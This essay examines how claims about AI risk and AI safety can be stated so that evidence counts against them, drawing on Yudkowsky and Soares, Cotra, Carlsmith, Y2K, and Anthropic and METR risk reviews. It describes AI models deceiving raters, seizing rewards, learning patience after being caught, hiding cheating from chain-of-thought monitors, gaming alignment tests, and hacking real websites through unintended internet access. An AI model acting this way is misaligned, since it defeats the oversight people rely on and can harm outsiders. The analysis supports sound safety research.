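| Self-improvement | The expected route to superintelligence | Likely or possible, but not needed for catastrophe | People might stumble into dangerous AI first |
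| Date | The institute's own AI between 2005 and 2020 | No forecast | The predicted AI did not arrive |
| MIRI's plan | Build a safe AI first | Stop everyone from building one | Alignment looked harder |
| Kind of failure | Values that are almost right | Values that look right in training and lead somewhere very different outside it | Current methods are too crude for a near miss |

Most of the old views were forecasts about how and when someone would build a superintelligence, and they did badly. But nobody has built one, so no event could have refuted the claim that it would be deadly, and there was no counterexample for the revisions to avoid. The revisions widened the claim's scope to include neural networks, which had been marginal to the old views. They may also have narrowed it in one respect, because the present wording would exclude a designed program that its makers understood,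 though Yudkowsky once expected even designed AIs to be deadly.

The revised claim only partly meets the four requirements for a fair scope condition. It meets the first because Yudkowsky and Soares stated its conditions before anyone had satisfied those conditions. But they stated them after language models had appeared, so they can't count facts they already knew about these models as successful predictions.

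A dispute about whether machines understand language shows why the dates matter. In an old MIRI thought experiment, a machine grants wishes in disastrous ways. Critics say that chatbots, which usually grasp what people mean, have made this fear obsolete. MIRI's defenders answer that they always expected a superintelligence to predict what people would say, and feared that it would not care. But one of them wished there were an archive of old conversations to prove how often they had said so. Critics can also reply that this understanding arrived early, in systems too weak to be dangerous, while developers still have time to use it.

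The second requirement is that people can check the condition without knowing the outcome. Inspectors could check the technique much more easily than the builders' understanding. The third requirement is that the condition follows from the reasons for the claim, and Collier's complaint has force here. If Yudkowsky expected the same catastrophe from designed AIs, the opacity of gradient descent can't be his whole reason for expecting it. *Contra Collier on IABIED* says that Yudkowsky's earlier argument was not only about values shifting during self-improvement, but also that nobody knew how to write down the right values or a process that would find them.

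If that is right, the thesis's scope has always depended mostly on the condition about knowledge, and the condition about current techniques mainly describes the form that ignorance takes today. This makes the thesis more consistent over time. It also means that a builder who changes only the technique should still fall within its scope.

The defense does worst on the fourth requirement, equal treatment of favorable and unfavorable evidence. Soares and Bensinger say that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess, vindicated the old argument that AI would far surpass humans. If a program that plays board games can be evidence about superintelligence, so can a well-behaved chatbot with far more general abilities. They could reply that AlphaZero is evidence about an AI's abilities, while the chatbot is evidence about its aims, which are easier to fake. That would justify giving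 the chatbot less weight, but not ignoring it.

Collier has also changed her position. In a reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she withdrew her statement that the book depends on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. She still thinks the book needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones, because it argues that present methods will fail, not just that they might. She would accept the claim that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, so her remaining disagreement is largely with the book's certainty.

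### Where the charge holds

No observation can refute the thesis before someone meets its conditions. The same is true of the opposite claim, that people would survive, so this is no reason to prefer either one. Critics can still fairly object that the thesis as a whole has no deadline and that its near-certainty needs more support than anyone has published.

Starting probabilities can't provide that support, because people choose them differently. Barnett starts from the record of past technologies, but someone else might start from what happened to other animals once humans became the most intelligent species. Neither comparison is close, since past technologies had no aims of their own and other animals didn't train the first humans.

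The charge is strongest against the premise that an AI could overpower humanity, which nobody can test directly and safely. It is weak against the premise about aims, as Barnett and colleagues show by offering a rival theory that "you do get what you train for." Natural selection, they argue, can influence an animal only through its genome, which holds little information and nothing that the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly, so it resembles learning in a brain more than it resembles evolution. A person who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

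Yudkowsky and Soares think you don't get what you train for. This disagreement covers existing models as well as future ones, so experiments on how training carries over to new situations can help settle it. If the results favor Barnett and colleagues, we should conclude that this part of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory was wrong, not that it was unfalsifiable.

Some of the critics' own forecasts are no easier to test. Barnett wrote in 2024 that the main risks would come long after people had gradually handed control to AIs, and nothing that happens in the next few years could refute that. His and his colleagues' forecast that developers will notice problems and correct them is easier to test, because a serious fault that persisted through repeated corrections would count against it. But they do not say how many failed corrections would change their minds. Their confidence that corrections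 will still work on an AI able to resist them relies on the same untested extrapolation as Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that they won't.

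## Conditions about human conduct: "by default", "without countermeasures", "present conditions"

A forecast that developers will notice and correct faults in their AIs is partly a forecast about people. Many warnings also depend on what people do, because they describe what AI will do if companies keep racing or if nobody takes special precautions. Company directors and ministers who believe such a warning may change the behavior it was based on.

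A warning can also change technique, since a worried company might look for a safer training method. But the company would then have to find one that works, whereas it could decide immediately to delay a release and reverse that decision a week later if a rival announces a better model. A condition about conduct can therefore hold, lapse and hold again within a year.

### Cotra's three assumptions

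Ajeya Cotra stated her conditions about conduct unusually clearly in 2022, when she worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Her essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, is about AI powerful enough to transform the world by speeding up science. She argued that such AI would more likely than not take over from humanity if three assumptions held:

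- Racing forward: companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- Human feedback scales far: companies train one large network on many varied tasks, rewarding it according to human judgments and other measures of performance, and this eventually produces models that can advance science on their own.
- Naive safety effort: companies work hard to make models behave well from day to day, but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

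Cotra thought the assumption about training was plausible. She adopted the other two "not because I believe they are true", but because discussions of takeover kept turning to how people would respond to warning signs. She first wanted to know what people would be responding to.

In her story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. The people who reward Alex sometimes make mistakes, so a model that understands them can get more reward by looking honest, and deceiving them when that helps, than by being honest. Magma then sets huge numbers of copies to work on research. The copies soon work too fast for anyone to follow, and Magma can judge them only by crude results such as profits. At that point, the copies can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by continuing to earn them.

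The safety assumption matters most if Alex tries too early and Magma catches it. Magma penalizes the attempt but keeps using Alex, which teaches Alex to be more patient. A company that stopped using Alex would interrupt this sequence, at least until a rival built something similar.

### How well the assumptions describe 2026

The assumption about training still holds fairly well. Developers now rely more on automatic scores, such as whether a program runs, but Cotra had included these. She also wrote that many researchers considered fully automatic rewards more dangerous than human feedback, so this change is no reason to think her argument no longer applies. Her claim does exclude some methods, such as rewarding a model for its internal computation, or supervising it so well that it reliably cannot deceive anyone. In late 2026, it was still unknown whether the standard recipe could produce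 models able to defeat humanity.

Cotra's assumption is about whether companies will stop before their models become strong enough to take over, and they could race throughout 2026 and still stop in time. They were racing that year. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, she said that development was so fast that companies were "forced to cut all manner of corners", and that they were not already in the habit of double- and triple-checking the tasks they train models on.

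The assumption about safety no longer fits as Cotra wrote it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside their own companies, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies that gave no special thought to takeover would be unlikely to have volunteered. Some also try to keep the monitors that read a model's reasoning separate from its training, so that the model doesn't learn to fool the monitors.

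Other practices look much like Magma's. Cotra, who now works at METR, described training in which some tasks reward cheating while others penalize it, and urged companies instead to remove the tasks that reward it. She had also heard people in Washington suggest punishing a model that misbehaves, which is roughly how Magma taught Alex patience. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, recorded in October 2025, is named after the companies' main plan. That plan is more ambitious than Magma's, but the AI helpers might not know how to make AI safe either.

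Cotra wrote in 2022 that the safety assumption might prove "effectively accurate" if the least cautious companies pulled ahead. The worry is reasonable, but a proponent could decide what "effectively" covers after seeing the outcome, unless Cotra listed in advance the precautions that would take a company outside the claim. Her list of excluded training methods covers some of these precautions, but she would need a similar list for monitoring, outside audits and decisions to pause.

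### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to predict people's reactions, which Cotra set aside. His report is about AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. These AIs also make plans and understand how power would help them, but they could fall well short of superintelligence. The argument has six premises, all about events by 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

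| Premise | Probability | How much it depends on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AIs becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Little, apart from investment |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Partly: it depends on what people want done and whether the work needs such AIs |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Partly: laws and lawsuits affect what looks attractive |
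| Some that people use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Heavily: it depends on how people respond to earlier failures |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Heavily: it depends on whether people can contain and correct the AIs |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Hardly at all |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

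His doubts about the fourth premise show how much his argument depends on human conduct. He expected a good number of warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster, so one would happen only if people responded badly to them. He also expected companies and governments to have strong reasons to avoid one. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation, and thought that less responsible developers would go ahead and put pressure on the rest.

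If people ignored every warning, the fourth and fifth premises of Carlsmith's argument might have probabilities of 90 and 70 percent. With his original figures for the other four premises, the overall probability would be about 12 percent. If people responded well and the two figures fell to 30 and 20 percent, it would be about 1 percent. These alternative figures are invented, but they show that two people could agree completely about the technology and still differ tenfold about the risk because they expect different conduct.

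New precautions therefore affect the two arguments differently. If governments imposed strict controls in 2027, Carlsmith would have reason to lower his estimate, because it included a guess about what governments would do, but Cotra's conditional claim would be as credible as before.

### Three readings of "by default"

Writers often use "by default" as shorthand for a condition about human conduct. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* explains the phrase as "in the absence of specific countermeasures", which is the nobody-acts reading. "By default" can also mean what usually happens, as when a lawyer says that such cases settle by default. On the present-course reading, it means what will happen if people carry on as they are, including the precautions they already take.

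Karnofsky comes close to the present-course reading when he recommends "nearcasting", or asking how things would go if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise similar to today's. Cold Takes compares this to asking where a ship is pointed now instead of where it will end up.

| Reading | An observation that would count against "AI takes over by default" |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts | A company with only ordinary product-safety measures runs an AI that could take over, and for decades it never tries |
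| Usual outcome | Researchers train 100 capable models by standard methods, and 90 of them leave a convincing chance to seize power alone |
| Present course | An AI that could take over arrives while precautions and institutions are much as they were in 2026, and people stay in control |

Researchers could make only the observation about 100 models before somebody builds an AI strong enough to take over, and it tests only whether models usually try. The usual-outcome reading also allows exceptions, since ten models out of 100 attempting takeover would be alarming but would not make such attempts usual.

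The same event can count differently under each reading. Suppose that monitoring software of a kind companies already used in 2026 catches a very powerful AI trying to take over, and engineers shut it down. On the present-course reading, this counts against the claim, since existing precautions were enough. On the nobody-acts reading, the monitoring was a countermeasure, so the claim didn't apply to the outcome, and the attempt itself supports the claim. On the usual-outcome reading, this is one case, and people would need to know about others to judge the claim.

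A claim about what happens if "nobody acts" also needs a baseline for what counts as acting. Magma, the company in Cotra's scenario, spends heavily to stop its model from lying, stealing or promoting hatred, so "without countermeasures" does not mean without any safety work. If "countermeasures" means whatever precautions are unusual at the time, each precaution stops counting as one once every company adopts it. The same wording would then make a stronger claim each year, because it would predict the same outcome despite more precautions. Giving the baseline a date, such as "with no more than the precautions of 2022", prevents this.

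Uncertainty about the period before superintelligence is a good reason to talk about defaults. A commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* thinks nobody can model that period with much confidence, and suggests that a similar intuition leads MIRI to speak of "default outcomes". But the period may matter a great deal. Another commenter thought that three years of working with AIs of nearly human ability would make a takeover about a third as likely. A description of the default that leaves out those three years is not a forecast of what will happen.

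### When a warning prevents its own test

Suppose governments and companies take strong precautions and no catastrophe occurs. The claim that AI would take over without countermeasures does not apply to this case, so the outcome is not evidence for or against it.

This happened with the year-2000 (Y2K) computer bug. Early programmers had saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's response, said experts had told him that the world as we knew it would end "if nobody did anything else". People did a great deal, and *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) puts the worldwide cost at up to $500 billion. In the first hour of the new year, the worst fault that Australia or New Zealand reported was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

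Quiggin, an economist who had publicly doubted the Y2K danger in 1999, points out that people who recommended extensive repairs ran little risk of blame, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. To find out whether they were right, he looked at places that had made fewer repairs. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Neither Italy nor most of the small businesses and schools that had not prepared had serious trouble.

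Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that a research company estimated that $70 billion was overspent on Y2K repairs. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission replied that the estimate relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on technology. Quiggin thinks this reply fails for Italy, where computers were widespread, and adds that old equipment should have made the bug worse. The American Y2K council also defended the repairs, suggesting that small firms don't report faults they fix quickly. Quiggin takes this as support for his view that most organizations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

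A more serious objection is that Italy had some protection. According to The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000), large companies in Italy and Spain did work on the problem, and countries that started early helped those that started late. Quiggin replies that borrowed knowledge could not have helped much if people had to check vast numbers of individual devices, as the official story claimed.

How much a quiet new year counts against the warnings depends on whether the country had prepared, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an unprepared country had an 80 percent chance of serious failures if the warnings were right and a 5 percent chance if they were wrong, while a prepared country had a 5 percent chance either way. In a prepared country, a quiet new year is then no evidence about the warnings. In an unprepared country, it had a 20 percent chance if the warnings were right and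 a 95 percent chance if they were wrong. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.21, which lowers confidence in the warnings from 50 percent to 17 percent. If there is an even chance that the country was prepared, the ratio is 0.61, and confidence falls only to 38 percent.

Quiggin also draws on evidence from 1999. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so some of their software had to handle 2000 dates early. A consulting firm had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, Quiggin argues that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

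Together, these facts are good evidence that many countries could have spent much less. They are weaker evidence against Koskinen's claim, which was about what would happen if everybody stopped making repairs, because Italy did little while other countries did a lot.

### The missing comparison for AI

A country that neglected the Y2K bug mostly endangered itself, but a careless AI developer could endanger everyone. Nobody can therefore test whether countermeasures are needed by letting one developer go without them and seeing whether humanity survives. Any comparison has to use weaker models and smaller harms.

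One could compare developers who train equally capable models by similar methods but take different precautions. An outside group would give all the models the same tests and count how often they tried to gain unauthorized access, switch off monitoring or hide what they had done. If the less cautious developers' models behaved as well as the others, this would undercut the claim that special countermeasures are needed. Much worse behavior would support the claim, even though nobody would have seen a takeover. METR's pilot, which assessed four companies over the same month, could be a starting point for such a comparison.

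The outside group is essential because a careful company looks harder for bad behavior and will probably find more of it. Comparing the companies' own incident reports could therefore make the most careless one look safest. Companies also volunteered for METR's assessment, and the least careful developers may be the least likely to volunteer. And if careful companies publish their methods, careless ones may copy them, as Italy may have benefited from American work on Y2K.

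An experiment inside one company would avoid most of these problems. The company could train two copies of a model, add the countermeasures to only one, and test both in isolation. The test would provide little evidence about a model strong enough to win, but it would show whether the countermeasures had any effect before people had to depend on them.

### How much institutional change is enough

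"Present conditions" often refers to institutions. In late 2026, companies were competing to build more powerful AI and no treaty stopped them. A claim about what will happen "under present conditions" should no longer apply if these conditions change enough, but they change slightly every month.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous AI. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A treaty that cut each developer's chance to 2 percent would reduce that to about 18 percent. A treaty that stopped only nine of them would reduce it to 10 percent if the tenth behaved as before, though the tenth might relax without rivals or hurry to exploit its lead. The risk falls gradually, with no obvious point at which present conditions end.

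The reasons for a claim can show when its conditions no longer hold. Carlsmith expects developers to take too much risk because most of the harm would fall on other people, because rivals overtake anyone who spends time on safety, and because some of the many developers will be reckless. A claim based on these reasons stops applying after a change in institutions only if the change removes them for every developer able to build a dangerous AI.

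By that standard, one company's decision to pause and voluntary audits both change very little, however useful the audits' findings. As Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast, METR has no formal authority and works through contracts with companies that agree to take part. A law that let inspectors block a release would change the incentives in one country. The claim would no longer apply if a treaty gave inspectors this power in every country with the necessary computers and the inspectors could recognize a dangerous model.

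The race does not strictly have to end for companies to maintain safety. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also compete to be first but have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, lawsuits and market forces set a minimum standard. So "a race with no enforced minimum standard" describes the condition better than "a race between companies".

It is harder to say whether people's ordinary reactions to accidents are part of "present conditions". Carlsmith expects serious AI failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and notes that nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power. If "present conditions" means the laws in force today, the claim could stop applying once an accident leads to a strict new law. If it means today's institutions reacting as they normally do, the claim still applies after the law passes,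 and the law's success would count against the claim. Anyone who predicts disaster under present conditions should say which meaning they intend before an accident happens.

A treaty also keeps the world outside the claim's scope only while people obey the treaty. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith's report for asking whether people will avoid a catastrophe, when they need to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If a treaty held until 2070 and collapsed in 2071, the catastrophe in Carlsmith's forecast would not have happened by the forecast's date, but the warning about what AI does without countermeasures would apply again after the collapse.

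## Scope conditions on claims that AI is safe or limited

People who say that AI is safe, or that it will never match human intelligence, also attach conditions to their claims. The most common condition is that the AI is still too weak to do serious harm. Companies try to make each model stronger than the last, so such a claim can be true of one model but not apply to its successor a few months later.

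### Anthropic's claim about its models of July 2026

Anthropic judged in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 15. In February it had called the same risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The most capable models the claim covers are Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic considered eight routes to disaster, including a model sabotaging safety research, corrupting its successors' training data or copying itself to outside computers. It excluded honest mistakes, so a disaster caused by an AI agent's carelessness would not refute the claim.

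Someone who fears superintelligence can accept all this without contradiction. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" and that he remained very worried about the future.

The claim is nearly as hard to test by waiting as the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. A year without a catastrophe had a probability of 99 percent if the yearly risk was 1 percent, and 90 percent if the risk was 10 percent, so such a year favors the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. Anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic was right therefore has to look at its reasons.

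For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that precautions would fail to prevent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that this multiplication is true by definition, so the result depends on Anthropic's reasons for thinking the numbers are small. The most important reason is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. If models can't hide a plot, finding no plot is good evidence that there wasn't one. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false.

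### Safe because weak

METR staff reviewed the argument in October. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

Some reasons for calling a model safe stay valid longer than others. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having dangerous aims and, if it has them, a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The risk is 0.1 percent. If its successor's chance of being able to cause one is 30 percent, and its chance of having dangerous aims is unchanged, the risk rises to 3 percent. Now suppose training had instead cut the chance of dangerous aims to 0.1 percent. The risk could then never exceed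 0.1 percent, however capable the model became, as long as the training kept working.

On METR's reading, Anthropic's claim resembles the first case, so the condition it depends on could stop holding with each new model. That wouldn't refute the claim about July, but the claim wouldn't apply to the new model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the July cutoff, so the report was already out of date when it was published.

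Greater capability would also weaken the evidence. A model that became better at causing harm would probably become better at hiding its intentions too, so a clean record would be weaker evidence that it was safe. Anthropic recognized this in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, published in April, which listed opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the capabilities relevant to risk. Anthropic also said that it did not believe the model's deception abilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence".

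A model's limited capabilities protect against some dangers better than others. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against plans that would require working reliably for a long time and evading detection, but less against harm from a single action. For example, a model that loses track of a month-long plan might still delete an important file.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in the pilot report that its assessment also applied to future models "within a specified scope of applicability". Specifying the scope is sensible because people can decide whether a new model qualifies before anything goes wrong. But if the scope depends on limited capability, it will soon exclude most new models.

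### Whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk

METR was not confident that they would. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A hypothetical example shows how much this doubt matters. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that the risk is higher than "low" at 20 percent. If Anthropic's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 10 percent of the time when it is higher, the verdict should reduce the reader's estimate to about 3 percent. If the second figure were 70 percent instead of 10, the estimate should fall only to about 16 percent.

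METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March, when it reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment, because the model might have recognized the tests. Cotra (2026) has the same worry about the industry as a whole, and writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies have improved their models or taught them to game the alignment benchmarks.

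Mowshowitz has a more concrete reason for doubt. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch misbehavior, but Mowshowitz notes that in one evaluation its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review of old records that it began after the incidents at OpenAI. The evidence was already in those records, which suggests that the monitors missed it. When Anthropic published the report, it had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project.

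These cases weaken the support for the claim that catastrophic risk was low, because they give reason to doubt the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed something worse. They don't refute the claim, since no catastrophe was close in any of them.

For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound but could not independently check the facts. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers' agreement with the verdict therefore supports it less than a separate investigation would, but their criticism is harder to dismiss because it starts from Anthropic's own account.

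### Warning thresholds

If a safety claim depends on limited capability, someone has to notice when the capability is no longer limited. Companies do this by setting thresholds, levels of ability that trigger a new assessment or stronger precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. If that threshold were crossed, new models would arrive faster, so every other capability-based claim would go out of date sooner.

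METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had much more access for this review, but its accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't tell for themselves whether the models crossed the threshold, and insiders may not be sure either.

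Anthropic also reworded its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. The new weapons threshold considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the new research wording is acceptable, but he expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act on a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. That would be good judgment, but it would mean that people could no longer use the published thresholds to predict what a company will do. Rewriting a threshold because a model is about to cross it is the safety advocate's version of ad hoc narrowing. A better understanding of the danger is a legitimate reason to rewrite a threshold, but the developer should be able to give that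 reason without referring to the model it plans to release.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many safety arguments, including Anthropic's, rely on models that write out their reasoning. The claim is roughly that if a model must think in readable text, and the text reflects what guides its actions, then monitors will catch a serious plot. Either condition can fail on its own. A model might become able to plan without writing anything down, or it might write a plausible account that has little to do with its plan.

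New designs, such as OpenAI's recurrent depth, threaten the first part. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported concerns in September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misbehavior. Anthropic has evidence that its own models are bad at reasoning opaquely, keeping things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. But that evidence comes largely from tests, where a model with strong covert abilities might conceal them.

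Ordinary training can stop the second part from holding, even if the model's design doesn't change. Suppose a model cheats on programming tasks and writes that it intends to, and developers start penalizing the sentences that reveal its intent. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it. If cheating still earns a higher score on the task, gradient descent may produce a model that cheats without saying so.

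The results would look like progress because monitors would flag fewer runs. Suppose the model cheats in 20 percent of runs and the cheating shows in its reasoning four times in five. Monitors flag 16 percent of all runs, and about 5 percent of unflagged runs involve cheating. After the training, the model cheats as often, but the cheating shows in its reasoning only one time in ten. Monitors now flag just 2 percent of runs, and about 18 percent of unflagged runs involve cheating.

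Developers can avoid this by hiding the written reasoning from whatever assigns the scores, but they don't always manage it. Anthropic disclosed that its training had exposed models' reasoning to this kind of pressure, and Mowshowitz describes the amount as "quite a lot". It is uncertain whether the condition still held for those models. The pressure might have done little harm, but clean reasoning from the models can't show that, because their reasoning would also look clean if the pressure had been harmful.

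The Mythos 5 incident is recent evidence on whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was on the real internet, and found that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this.

How much this weakens the safety argument depends on what monitors use the written reasoning for. The reasoning was a poor guide to why the model attacked, but it did not hide that the model was working on an attack. A monitor looking for plans to harm outsiders could have used it, though excusing the plan because the model "believed" its targets were simulated would have been a serious mistake. The incident is strong evidence against the claim that written reasoning reveals a model's motives, and only weak evidence against the claim that it reveals what the model is about to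 do.

To refute the weaker claim, researchers would need to find a model that carried out a complicated plot while its reasoning, which had never been penalized in training, showed no sign of it. If the reasoning had been penalized, the claim would not apply to that model, and defenders could fairly say so if they had kept records of the training.

### The claim that language models can't reach general intelligence

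Some people are reassured by the thought that current AI will hit a limit. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, are the best-known skeptics about language models, but neither says that AGI is impossible. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but will not be a language model, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

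LeCun has often supported his view with a simple calculation. A language model writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has an independent chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n pieces stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each piece of an answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces has about a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 pieces has less than one chance in 20,000. By this calculation, long chains of reasoning should almost always fail.

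Reasoning models show that this argument is wrong. They usually do better on hard problems when they write very long chains of thought, because they can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. The errors are therefore neither independent nor permanent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without running any programs.

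A skeptic could reply that reasoning models are not "pure" language models, because their developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning. The four tests for ad hoc narrowing help judge this reply. The condition is checkable, since developers know how they trained a model and whether it used tools. But the exemption does not follow from the reason for the claim, because LeCun's calculation applies to anything that writes one piece at a time, as reasoning models still do. If "pure" means trained only to predict text, the claim also excludes the 2022 version of ChatGPT, which was already trained on human feedback. The claim would then never have covered any major chatbot, so it could not help predict what chatbots will do.

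Marcus has a better case where models use tools. He stated the condition in advance, arguing for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules long before chatbots could run programs. The condition also follows from his reasons, because he thinks networks alone handle rules unreliably, and a program handles them exactly. A language model that writes a program, runs it and uses the result is a loose version of what he recommended. He can fairly count its success in his favor, but this makes his view less reassuring, because the missing symbolic part was easy to add.

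A scope condition must also apply equally to evidence for and against a claim. A skeptic who sets aside a reasoning model's proof because the model is not a pure language model must also set aside its blunders. Skeptics who post a reasoning model's silly mistake as evidence that language models can't think are applying the condition only to evidence against their claim.

The broad claim that no language model will become AGI is still unrefuted, because nobody has built a system that everyone accepts as AGI. But language models have come closer to it. Mowshowitz reports that on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Mythos 5 scored only 50.3 percent, so progress on the test was uneven.

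Even if the claim is true, it may not be very reassuring. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that laboratories have no reason to gamble on a new approach while language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried the alternatives they already had, then progress resuming where language models left off. He may overestimate how easily they would find an alternative that works.

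### What would change each side's mind, and who pays for mistakes

| Claim | What should make its defenders give it up | Who pays if they misjudged its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: a superintelligence built with roughly current techniques and understanding would kill everyone | Such a machine runs for decades and people are fine | People who go without the benefits of AI that would have been safe |
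| Anthropic: catastrophic risk from misalignment was low in July 2026 | Researchers find that those models could evade monitoring and had dangerous aims | Potentially everyone, if people extend the claim to models it doesn't fit |
| Monitors can catch serious plots in readable reasoning | A model hides a plot although training never penalized its reasoning | Whoever relies on the monitors, and potentially everyone |
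| LeCun and Marcus: language models will not become AGI | A system they had agreed to call a language model does the full range of human mental work | Workers and governments who put off preparing |

Only the first of these claims would take a superintelligence to refute. Researchers can study the July models for years, with better tools than Anthropic had at the time, so Anthropic's claim is easier to refute in principle. In practice, refuting it depends on access to the models and to the evidence Anthropic redacted.

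The severity of a mistake affects how much doubt is tolerable, but not what counts as evidence. Suppose that delaying a release to repeat a safety assessment causes a loss of one unit, and that releasing a model whose capabilities have grown beyond what its assessment covered causes a loss of 1,000. If the new assessment would catch the problem, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a problem exceeds one in 1,000. A permanent worldwide ban would cause a far greater loss than a short delay, so it needs much stronger evidence.

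The people who judge the scope of a safety claim often wouldn't suffer most of the harm if they misjudged it. Anthropic decides whether an old assessment still fits a new model, and it earns money from releasing the model, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say. Outside reviewers can partly correct for this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing the company, had the power to request an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

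## Stating a risk claim so that evidence can count against it

Outside reviewers can hold someone to a claim only if its wording settles what would count as failure. Take a sentence of the kind people might say after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book:

> Superintelligence built with current techniques would kill us all.

It can be rewritten one term at a time. The numbers used here are only examples, and Yudkowsky and Soares have not endorsed them.

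### Rewriting the claim

"Current techniques" has several readings, so an inspector needs a list of features to check instead:

1. An automatic process set the AI's internal numbers by selecting for measured performance.
2. Nobody wrote its aims in a form that people can read and verify.
3. Its builders, after studying its internals without running it, predicted its behavior in unfamiliar situations no better than outsiders who had seen only its past behavior.

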